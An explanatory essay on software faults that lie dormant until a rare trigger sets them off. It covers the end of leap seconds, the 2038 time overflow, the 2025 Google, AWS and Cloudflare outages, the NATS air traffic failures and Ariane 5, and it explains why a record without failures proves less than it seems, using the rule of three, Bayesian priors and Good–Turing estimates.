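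Member states at the General Conference on Weights and Measures adopted the resolution in Versailles on 15 October 2026. From 20 May 2027 there will be no more leap seconds, and UTC may differ from the Earth's rotation by up to 3,600 seconds. Luo (2026) reports in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the chair of the time committee called the decision especially timely because a negative leap second would be unprecedented and could bring additional risks for critical infrastructure.

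The conference dealt with untested leap-second code by making sure that no system will have to run it. This takes less effort than testing and is more certain to work, but it was possible only because leap seconds are a human rule. In 2012 Huston had hoped that engineers would instead finally debug the code, and noted that a bug is more likely to be found the more often it is triggered. By 2026 that was unlikely, since the last leap second was almost ten years in the past and much software had never handled one.

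A much larger correction now lies in the distant future. Explaining Science says it is thousands of years away, but its own figure for the slowing of the Earth, 1.8 milliseconds per day per century, gives an earlier date. If the day is exactly 24 hours long now, then over the next T centuries it will be too long by 0.9 × T milliseconds on average:

0.0009 × T seconds a day × 36,525 × T days = 32.9 × T² seconds

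This reaches 3,600 seconds when T is about 10.5, or in roughly 1,050 years. Dimarcq and Tavella also expect it to take about a millennium. Christian Bizouard of the Earth rotation service called the change "pushing back the decision", as quoted in Slashdot's *World's Timekeepers Vote to Eliminate the Leap Second* (2026).

The risk of that correction will depend on how people make it. If they insert an hour into UTC itself, they will rely on code that has never run. If each country instead moves its time zone by an hour, one option Dimarcq and Tavella mention, computers can treat the change like the start or end of daylight saving time, which many of them already handle twice a year.

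The new limit also creates a smaller problem that will arrive sooner. Navigation satellites broadcast the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation, and the current GPS and BeiDou messages can hold a difference of at most 63 seconds. By the same arithmetic, the difference will exceed 63 seconds in about 140 years. Dimarcq and Tavella are confident that operators will have updated the satellites by then. They are probably right, but programmers in the 1970s would also have expected two-digit years to be replaced in time.

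### The year 2038

Another deadline is only eleven years away. Unix and the systems descended from it, including Linux and macOS, store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older versions keep this in a signed 32-bit number, which overflows at the same value as the 787's counter is thought to have done:

2^31 seconds = 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 8 seconds

A signed 32-bit counter of seconds since 1 January 1970 overflows at 03:14:08 UTC on 19 January 2038. The clock on any system that still uses this format will then jump back to 13 December 1901.

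A 64-bit number removes the limit for any practical purpose, and most modern computers use one. But a program can run into the fault well before 2038 if it handles later dates. Software for 30-year mortgages has had to deal with such dates since 2008. In another case, a colleague sent Bellovin a file with the mistaken date of 1 January 2103. His Mac displayed it as 24 November 1966, although macOS itself keeps time in 64 bits. He suspected that some old code in the display program was still truncating the value to 32 bits. A Linux machine showed the year as 2103.

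An attacker can also trigger the 2038 failure today by setting a vulnerable device's clock forward. In 2025, the security researchers Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino warned that many devices accept the time from external sources without checking it. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* lists ways to change the time, including imitating GPS signals and sending false messages in the protocol that computers use to synchronise their clocks. Dover Fueling Solutions confirmed that its ProGauge devices, which monitor fuel tanks at petrol stations, were vulnerable, and released a patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes how an attacker could use the flaw, CVE-2025-55068, to change the system time and possibly put a gauge out of service.

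Umbelino has confirmed that the 2038 fault affects cars, routers, printers, alarms and other products, and has found hundreds of thousands of potentially affected devices that anyone can reach over the internet. He is also concerned about power plants, aircraft and missile systems, but has no test results for them. He and Darley doubt that owners can replace or update everything in time, partly because many of the computers are built into other equipment. They advise owners to find their most critical systems first and to make contingency plans for those they cannot repair. Because a date triggers the fault, owners can test a spare device with the attackers' method, setting its clock to 18 January 2038 and letting it run for a day or two.

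## Case reports of empty fields, exceeded limits and switches used for the first time

A blank field, a list that has grown too long or a switch used in a new way can cause a failure on any day of ordinary work. Such failures come with much less warning than calendar failures, whose dates anyone can look up years ahead. Four large internet outages in 2025 and two failures of British air traffic control began with triggers like these, and the operator or an independent panel published a detailed account of each.

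### Google's blank fields

Before a program's request to Google Cloud goes through, software called Service Control checks that the customer is allowed to make it and is within quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database of policies, but policy changes reach every region's database within seconds because quotas apply worldwide.

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check. Engineers installed the code one region at a time, so that any fault would appear in one place before it could spread. No fault appeared, because the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

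At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update inserted a policy with blank fields. Every copy of Service Control read it, ran the new code, tried to use the missing data and crashed. Each copy then restarted and crashed again. According to Google's full incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the new code's off-switch everywhere within 40 minutes.

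Smaller regions recovered before the large Iowa region, where recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The copies of Service Control there restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from, because Google had not programmed them to wait for random intervals before trying again. Google (2025) put the whole outage at three hours and listed more than 70 affected cloud products, as well as Gmail, Calendar and Meet. Google first notified customers about an hour late, because the outage had also taken down the page where it posts such notices.

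Google conceded that the code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn a feature on for internal projects first and then region by region. Google said staging would have caught the problem if there had been a flag, but that is probably too confident. A flag would have helped only if a policy with blank fields had turned up while the feature was still limited to a few projects. The first such policy took two weeks to appear, and by then engineers might well have turned the feature on everywhere.

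### Amazon's empty address record

DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon Web Services (AWS) services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, software called the DNS Planner regularly produces a plan of which addresses the name should lead to. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

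Late on 19 October 2025, two Enactors got in each other's way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force and began to apply it to a list of addresses. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them to the whole list.
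3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. One of these was the old plan that the first Enactor had just put into force.

DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a new plan. Engineers had to repair the record by hand and finished at 2:25 am, more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

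Every step did what its designers intended, and a test of any one of them would have passed. A tester would have had to delay one Enactor at the right moment, and for long enough, while another overtook it to find the fault. AWS ran three Enactors to guard against the loss of one, and this redundancy made a conflict between two of them possible.

Repairing the record did not end the outage. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a short lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had expired, and trying to renew them all at once took so long that the attempts timed out and the software had to queue them again. AWS had no established procedure for this condition. Engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted machines selectively. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after the start, but it did not finish restoring some customers'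 Redshift data warehouses until 4:05 am the next day.

### Two limits that were too low

Cloudflare, whose address servers had failed at the leap second of 2016, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model works from a list of traits, called features, in a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network. To save time, the software that reads the file reserves memory in advance for 200 features, and about 60 were in use.

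At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database from which Cloudflare builds its file of features. The query that gathers the features listed a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in. Until then it had returned one set of columns, but after the change it also returned the same columns from an underlying database, which filled the file with duplicates. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the software that routes customers' traffic stopped with an error once the file held more than 200 features. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, writes that the number of rows more than doubled. But 60 features would have had to more than triple to pass 200, and he doesn't account for the difference.

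The cause was hard to identify because the network kept recovering and then failing again. Engineers were changing the database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had run the query. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and all services were normal by 17:06. Prince called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

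A limit more than three times normal use must have seemed generous, and programmers had less reason to expect a bad file because it came from Cloudflare's own systems. Prince promised that Cloudflare would check such files as strictly as it checks user input.

A flight server at the British air traffic provider NATS also shut down at a limit, in December 2014, but that limit was wrong. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the report of an independent enquiry, traces the fault to the 1990s. The server built tables of the roles that controllers and supervisors were filling. There could be up to 193 roles, but one check compared the size of the table with 151, the maximum for civil roles alone.

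On 11 December 2014, NATS added military controllers, which brought the number of roles in use to 153 for the first time. The next afternoon, someone pressed the wrong button on a workstation and put it into Watching Mode, a display mode that NATS had found unnecessary in 1998. Staff had been entering this mode by mistake a few times a week without harm, but this time the server built a table with 153 entries, failed its own check and shut down. The workstation automatically resent the command to the backup server, which failed in the same way. Controllers had the system back after 65 minutes.

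The tests had come close to the limit. Acceptance testing used more than 130 roles but fewer than 151. The team that tested later versions preferred a setup with 146 roles, 141 for controllers and 5 for supervisors, because it resembled real operations. They could have reached 193 in their laboratory, but only with an arrangement that real controllers could not have used.

A tester who filled the table to its stated maximum of 193 and then put one workstation into each of its five modes would have found this fault in five tests, without trying every combination of modes across the workstations. Walmsley and colleagues argue that complete testing was impractical because trying every combination, at one second each, would take around 100 years. If anything, this estimate is too low. With five modes each, 14 workstations have 5^14, or about 6.1 billion, combinations, which would take more than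 190 years to test, and the laboratory had 78 controller workstations.

NATS had also had a warning in 1996, while the system was still in development, when a similar fault in the same package of code brought down both servers. Engineers fixed the faulty function, but the enquiry found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the rest of the package for the same mistake.

### The flight plan with two DVLs

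On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, a different NATS system failed on a single flight plan. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned from an outside panel, reconstructs the failure. The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and listed the waypoints (named positions) along its route. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added more waypoints, as it normally does.

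The NATS software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it. The first two candidates were not in that plan. The third was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The plan did contain a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from the UK long before its entry.

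The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. Both had stopped working within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the automatic system handled about 800 an hour at busy times. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

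Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours. Engineers spent much of this time dealing with a loop that nobody at NATS understood. The system removed a plan from its queue only after processing it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front, and each time engineers reconnected the software, it received that plan again. NATS contacted the supplier only after more than four hours. The supplier's engineers estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes.

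NATS concluded in its own investigation that the failure required a combination of six attributes in the flight plan, and that testers could hardly have predicted this combination. It also noted that the system had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without this problem.

Two of the panel's findings weaken this defence. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the supplier's programmers left that logic out, so the general problem was known even if the combination was not. NATS also tested the 2018 version in June 2024 and found that it would have survived, because a separate check would have sent the nonsensical result to a person and gone on to the next plan. The supplier dropped that check when it rewrote the software in 2021, so only the plans processed after the rewrite are evidence about the version that failed.

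### Cloudflare's emergency switch

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with a change meant to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Its engineers were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool then, so they turned it off.

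Cloudflare's engineers used a killswitch, an emergency control that disables a misbehaving rule across the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare had used it several times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to record the results of the further set, which had not run, and stopped with an error.

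Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for 28 percent of the web traffic it serves. It describes the fault as a simple coding error that had gone undetected for many years.

It also remarks that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error. The faulty code was in Lua, which lets a programmer use a field without handling the case where it is missing, so the mistake shows only when that line runs without the field. The remark is fair for this particular error, because in Rust a value's type shows whether it can be missing, and the compiler rejects a program that uses such a value without handling that case. Cloudflare was already moving customers to a replacement written in Rust, and the replacement handled the same change without failing.

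But the code that crashed in the November outage was written in Rust. The check on the number of features returned either a result or an error, and the programmer had handled this with an instruction called "unwrap", which takes the result if there is one and otherwise stops the program. The compiler accepts this because crashing counts as handling the error. The older software kept running, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many human visitors too.

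A strict language therefore makes programmers decide what to do about a missing value, but they can still decide badly. This still helps because a reviewer can search a program for every "unwrap" but not for a check that nobody wrote. Types help less when the value itself is wrong. The faulty NATS module of 2014 was written in Ada, another strongly typed language, and 151 is as valid a number as 193. A compiler also accepts a 32-bit counter as readily as a 64-bit one. Rust would not have prevented Amazon's failure either, because a machine acted on a check that was no longer correct.

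### Staged code and unstaged data

In three of the four outages of 2025, engineers introduced one change carefully, and something else then reached every machine almost at once.

| Outage | Introduced in stages | Sent everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June | New quota check | Policy with blank fields, within seconds |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | Database permissions | Oversized feature file, within minutes |
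| Cloudflare, 5 December | Larger inspection size | Command to disable the test tool, within seconds |

In a staged rollout, engineers install new code on a few machines, compare them with the rest and continue if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal a fault only if those machines already receive the data that triggers it. If that data arrives after the rollout is complete and spreads faster than the code did, all the machines fail together. Google's region-by-region rollout therefore gave no protection against the blank fields.

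Companies treat data and settings differently from code partly because people think of them as harmless, but also because there are good reasons to send them out quickly. Bot operators constantly change tactics, so a feature file becomes less useful as it ages. A customer's quota has to be the same everywhere. An emergency switch would be of little use if it took a day to reach every machine. After these outages, Google and Cloudflare both committed to rolling out such changes gradually too, but Cloudflare had not finished this work when the December outage occurred. The same kind of failure has since affected AI models directly. Google Cloud (2026) attributes almost two hours of errors on 27 February 2026 to a configuration change in the Gemini safety filter, which opened a code path that failed on certain requests.

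Sending data out in stages should work well against faults that cause an immediate crash. If Google had sent its policy to one region and waited ten minutes, the other regions would probably have stayed up. Staging would not have helped NATS in 2023, because a flight plan is a single item that has to go to the system that processes it. Keeping the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary would have been more useful there. Staging would also have missed the fault in the 787's counter. Even if Boeing had installed the generator software on one aircraft and watched it for six months, the trial would have ended before the fault appeared on day 248.

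### Why safeguards hide faults

Much of the code that failed in these outages was a safeguard. Cloudflare's killswitch disables faulty rules, and its limit of 200 features keeps a program from using too much memory. The British servers shut down so that controllers would not receive wrong data.

While AWS was recovering from its outage, new servers came into use before their network settings had reached them. Health checks then failed on working equipment, and an automatic safeguard removed it from service, which made the shortage worse until engineers turned the safeguard off. AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the account system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not operate and the site turned legitimate customers away.

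Safeguards are prone to dormant faults partly because they seldom run. Code that handles ordinary requests may run millions of times a day, so a serious fault in it usually shows quickly. An emergency switch may run only a few times a year, in slightly different circumstances each time. Cloudflare's engineers had used their killswitch successfully before, but only on other types of rule.

Designers also tend to plan for one kind of failure. Both NATS backups were meant mainly for a hardware failure in the primary. Resending the same input to an identical copy makes sense after a hardware failure, but not after a software fault. A fault in a safeguard can also do unusual damage, because a safeguard can often stop a server, delete records or change a whole network in seconds.

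When a safeguard works, there is usually no outage to report, so these cases don't show that safeguards are less reliable than other code. Google's off-switch worked in June 2025, and the flight server's backup arrangement had worked for twelve years before the double failure of 2014. Only surveys of many faults can show how often error-handling code is to blame.

NATS and the review panel disagreed about what the flight-plan software should have done in 2023. NATS argued that stopping was the safest response, because the software could not determine whether the problem lay in one plan or many. It also argued that the error made it impossible to pass the plan to a person. The panel thought the system should have been able to set the plan aside and continue. The later discovery about the 2018 version strongly supports the panel, because that version would have done almost exactly this.

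Continuing to run after a fault also has risks. Cloudflare plans to make its software fall back on an earlier good file, or let traffic through without a bot score, when a file is corrupt or too large. This would keep websites available, but without a score, customers who rely on it would have no protection from bots in the meantime. The equivalent in air traffic control would be using unchecked flight data, which controllers could not accept. The new fallback code will also run only when something has gone wrong, so a fault in it could stay hidden for as long as the killswitch fault did unless engineers test it with bad files.

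## What a record without failures can prove

A record without failures is evidence of reliability. NATS had such a record before its 2023 failure, having processed 15 million flight plans in about five years. A simple formula gives the strength of this evidence, which is usually weaker than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of failing on each run and has completed n runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and p never changes, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce so good a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left is the one for which:

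(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If nothing has gone wrong in n runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3 percent.

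For NATS, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 15 million, or one failure in 5 million flight plans. The system handled about 5 million plans every 20 months, so its clean record was compatible with a failure every 20 months. The 2021 rewrite made the relevant record shorter than 15 million plans.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of runs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the best-known target in civil aviation, which is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. To support that claim with 95 percent confidence, testers would need:

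3 × 1,000,000,000 = 3 billion failure-free hours

3 billion ÷ 8,766 hours in a year = about 342,000 years

The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, at the target failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That implies some 100 million hours of operation, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. The whole fleet could therefore fly for all 30 years and provide only a thirtieth of the evidence needed to show that it had met the target.

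Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), came to the same conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
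| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They also examined three possible ways round the problem, including testing faster than real time. This works for a system that seldom receives an input. If it gets one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. But a flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and would need over a million years of testing at the same speed.

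Another approach is to fit a trend to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. Even if the trend held down to the target failure rate, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The remaining option is to run several separately written versions and multiply their failure probabilities together, which is valid only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour. If failures were independent, the chance of two versions failing together would be about 1 in 10 billion. If the true figure were 1 in 10 million, a 100-year test would most likely still show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of one by a factor of a thousand.

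Long waits of this kind occur in ordinary software too. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. One machine would probably never show such a fault, but among 5,000 machines it would appear about once a year.

A record without failures can support more modest claims. British nuclear guidelines of the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, by the rule of three, and a good simulator could supply them.

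### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics expresses that knowledge as a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and revises it using the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first tried a prior meant to represent ignorance, in which every failure rate is equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is then:

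t ÷ (t + s)

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate, and all possible rates are treated as equally likely before it runs. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. These assumptions also give the same 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate as the rule of three, about 3/t after t hours without a failure.

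Engineers know something about a system they have built, as Littlewood and Strigini admit. So they asked what an engineer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already put that chance at 46 percent, so the test raises it by only four points.

A strong prior therefore needs strong evidence, and a good development method doesn't provide enough. If all of a company's last ten projects met their target, and nothing else is known about its method, the expected chance that the next one will is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance of missing the target is far higher than one in a billion.

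*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends the use of prior knowledge, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions, and a deliberately cautious 95 percent bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Computers had become cheap enough to simulate far more testing, they wrote, so doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging each result now mattered more. They also wanted more attention paid to the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults at all. Good practice and formal proof are evidence of perfection but not of any particular failure rate.

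A test without failures is strong evidence against a fault only if the fault would probably have shown up in it. Suppose reviews and proofs justify 90 percent confidence that a program has no faults, and that a faulty program would fail about once in 1,000 hours. A faulty program would then have only about a 5 percent chance of running for 3,000 hours without failing. If the program does run that long without failing, the chance that it is faulty drops from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. But if a fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours, the same test leaves that chance at almost exactly 10 percent.

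Aviation's software standard sets no numerical target, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate one, and prescribes development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this replaces a demonstration with something weaker. By 2011, they noted, others were using arguments like theirs to defend the standard, reasoning that there is no point in asking for a billion hours if nobody can demonstrate it. But the arithmetic shows only that testing can't establish the figure, and gives no reason to think that the prescribed practices can.

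### Why 30,000 aircraft-days leave out day 249

All of these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays constant, and the 787's counter violates that assumption completely.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each stay powered for 30 days without a failure before their operators switch them off. That makes 30,000 aircraft-days, and the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000 per day. An operator who wanted to leave one aircraft on for 249 days might multiply this by 249 and accept a risk of 2.5 percent, but an aircraft with the 248-day fault is certain to fail in that time.

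The error is to treat all aircraft-days as alike. The rule gives a sensible answer when it is applied to each day of running separately. A thousand aircraft got through each of the first 30 days, so the bound for each of those days is 0.3 percent. No aircraft reached day 31, so n is zero and there is no bound for that day or any later one, including day 249. Another 10,000 aircraft run for the same 30 days would tighten the first 30 bounds, but later days would still have none. A single generator control unit left running on a bench for 249 days would have exposed the fault with less than a hundredth of the fleet's running time.

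The Bayesian calculation gives the same result. The counter fault cannot cause a failure within 30 days, so it doesn't affect a unit's chance of surviving that long. Surviving 30 days therefore doesn't change the probability that a unit has the fault.

A constant failure rate also lets testers run more copies for less time, as in the table above, where 10,000 systems do in 114 years what one would do in more than a million. This doesn't help find a fault that depends on how long each system has been running. Butler and Finelli write in a footnote that if the chance of failure changed with time, testers would have to put the system into the state it would have at each moment of interest and test it there. They thought this made a hopeless problem harder, but it makes the problem much easier for a counter, because a tester who knows that the counter exists can start it just below its maximum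 and wait a few seconds.

### Estimating the unseen from what was seen once

Testers can often record more than whether a run failed. They may, for example, record which path each input took through the program, meaning which sequence of instructions it caused to run. The Good–Turing estimate uses such records to work out how much remains unseen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, and Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is approximately:

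kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

To see why, we can shuffle the observations so that each is equally likely to come last. The last one was new when it arrived only if its kind appears exactly once in the whole set. The chance that the last one was new is therefore the share of observations whose kind appears exactly once, and the next observation should be about as likely to be new.

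The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks this with a simulation of the Enigma problem. Among 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1 percent chance that the next message will use a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 percent used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Now take a fuzzing campaign, in which a tool runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. Suppose that after a million inputs, 12 paths have been seen once:

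12 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000012, or about one new path in every 83,000 inputs

If no input has crashed the program so far, one that does will probably have to take a new path. Most new paths are harmless, so the chance that the next input reveals a crash should be below the Good–Turing estimate for new paths, 12 in a million. The rule of three gives a tighter bound on crashes from the same campaign, 3 in a million. But that bound is the same for any million clean inputs, whether the tool stopped finding new paths long ago or still finds them every few seconds. The Good–Turing estimate is lower in the first case, which helps a tester decide when to stop.

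In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed the estimate as a measure of residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a fault when none has appeared so far. He borrowed the method from ecologists, who use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. His main example is a week-long test that produced no crashes in libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the tool had taken 447 paths exactly once, for an estimate of 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimate was below 1 in a million.

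The shuffling argument works only if the order of the observations makes no difference, so future inputs must come from the same distribution as past ones. Böhme says his claims hold only for inputs his tool can generate. Even within that range, the distribution can shift, because many tools concentrate on whatever has recently led to new code. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, a related formula predicted that the share of the program's statements executed would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 percent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent.

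In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators greatly underestimate the risk when a tool adapts in this way. A tester who relies on them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

The estimate can also be far too high when testers count individual pieces of code rather than whole paths, as Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. One input that reaches a new region may add a thousand pieces seen only once. In their example, this happens on the hundredth input, and the estimated probability of something new comes out at 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one such piece, which gives a more believable 3 in 100. In tests on eight real programs, this cut the typical error to about a fifth.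 The correction accounts for pieces of code that appear together, but its theory still assumes a fixed distribution.

None of these refinements would have found the 787's fault. If a tool restarted the generator software before each input, the count would start from zero every time. The tool could exhaust every path it could reach, and the estimate would fall to zero with the fault still in place. Estimates of rare behaviour in language models, which extrapolate from a sample of outputs, also assume that future inputs will resemble those already tested.

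### Ariane 5 and the record of Ariane 4

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) shows how engineers on the Ariane 5 programme lost the rocket on its first flight after wrongly trusting software because of its good service record.

The code that failed was serving no purpose at the time. It was designed to align the inertial reference system before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, controllers could restart the countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change code that worked well.

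When programmers wrote the software, they found seven variables that might overflow during conversion. To keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The one that later overflowed had stayed within its limit on Ariane 4 flights. But Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, which pushed the variable past the 16-bit maximum while the unneeded code was still running.

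Every Ariane 4 launch had run this code, but only at Ariane 4's velocities. A thousand successful flights would have justified an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the chance of failure on the next Ariane 4 flight, but no bound for the first Ariane 5 flight.

The project partners knew Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which would have exposed the mistake, but agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. In 1992, they also decided to replace the real units with software models in full-flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have revealed the failure. After the accident, investigators ran the software in a simulation using the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

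### When past service is good evidence

The Ariane 5 Board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it to be correct. That is sound advice for a new rocket, but past service can still be evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, whose complex software reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Only statistics from many switches in daily use could have established that record. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he warns, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

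A system's service record is good evidence if its operational profile (the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in use) has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. Anyone who relies on past service should therefore have to show that the old and new profiles match.

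The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption the code makes about the values it receives, check the range of each variable, and include the trajectory in specifications and tests. The largest value that the unprotected variable had reached on Ariane 4 would have been more useful to know than the number of successful flights, because comparing it with the value expected on Ariane 5 would have been enough to show that Ariane 4's record was not evidence that the code was safe on the new rocket.

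Even a small change in operating conditions can matter, as it did when NATS added military controllers to its flight server. People can also compare only the conditions they think to list, and few operators would list how long a machine has been switched on.

Keeping the operating profile fixed is sometimes easier than proving that it hasn't changed. The FAA did this for the 787 by requiring scheduled power-downs, which kept every aircraft well within the eight months of running that Boeing had tested in its laboratory. But that test covered only the generator control units, so it provided no evidence about the system with the 51-day limit.

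## Which faults escape testing, and what test coverage predicts

Engineers can try to provoke failures before a system enters service instead of waiting for its operating record to grow. Their tests miss some faults, and surveys of those faults show where testers should have looked.

### Errors that programs handled badly

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) picked 198 serious failures at random from the bug trackers of five distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They call 48 of these failures catastrophic because all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

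In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an earlier, minor error and then handled it wrongly. Bad error handling played a part in only 25 percent of the other failures. Some of this gap arises because engineers design clusters to survive the loss of a machine, so one fault can rarely bring down a whole cluster unless the recovery code fails as well. The catastrophic sample is small, and 21 of its 48 failures came from HBase. But in an older study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, faulty recovery also caused a larger share of high-impact failures (36 percent) than of all failures (21 percent).

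Many of the mistakes were elementary:

| Fault in the error handling | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
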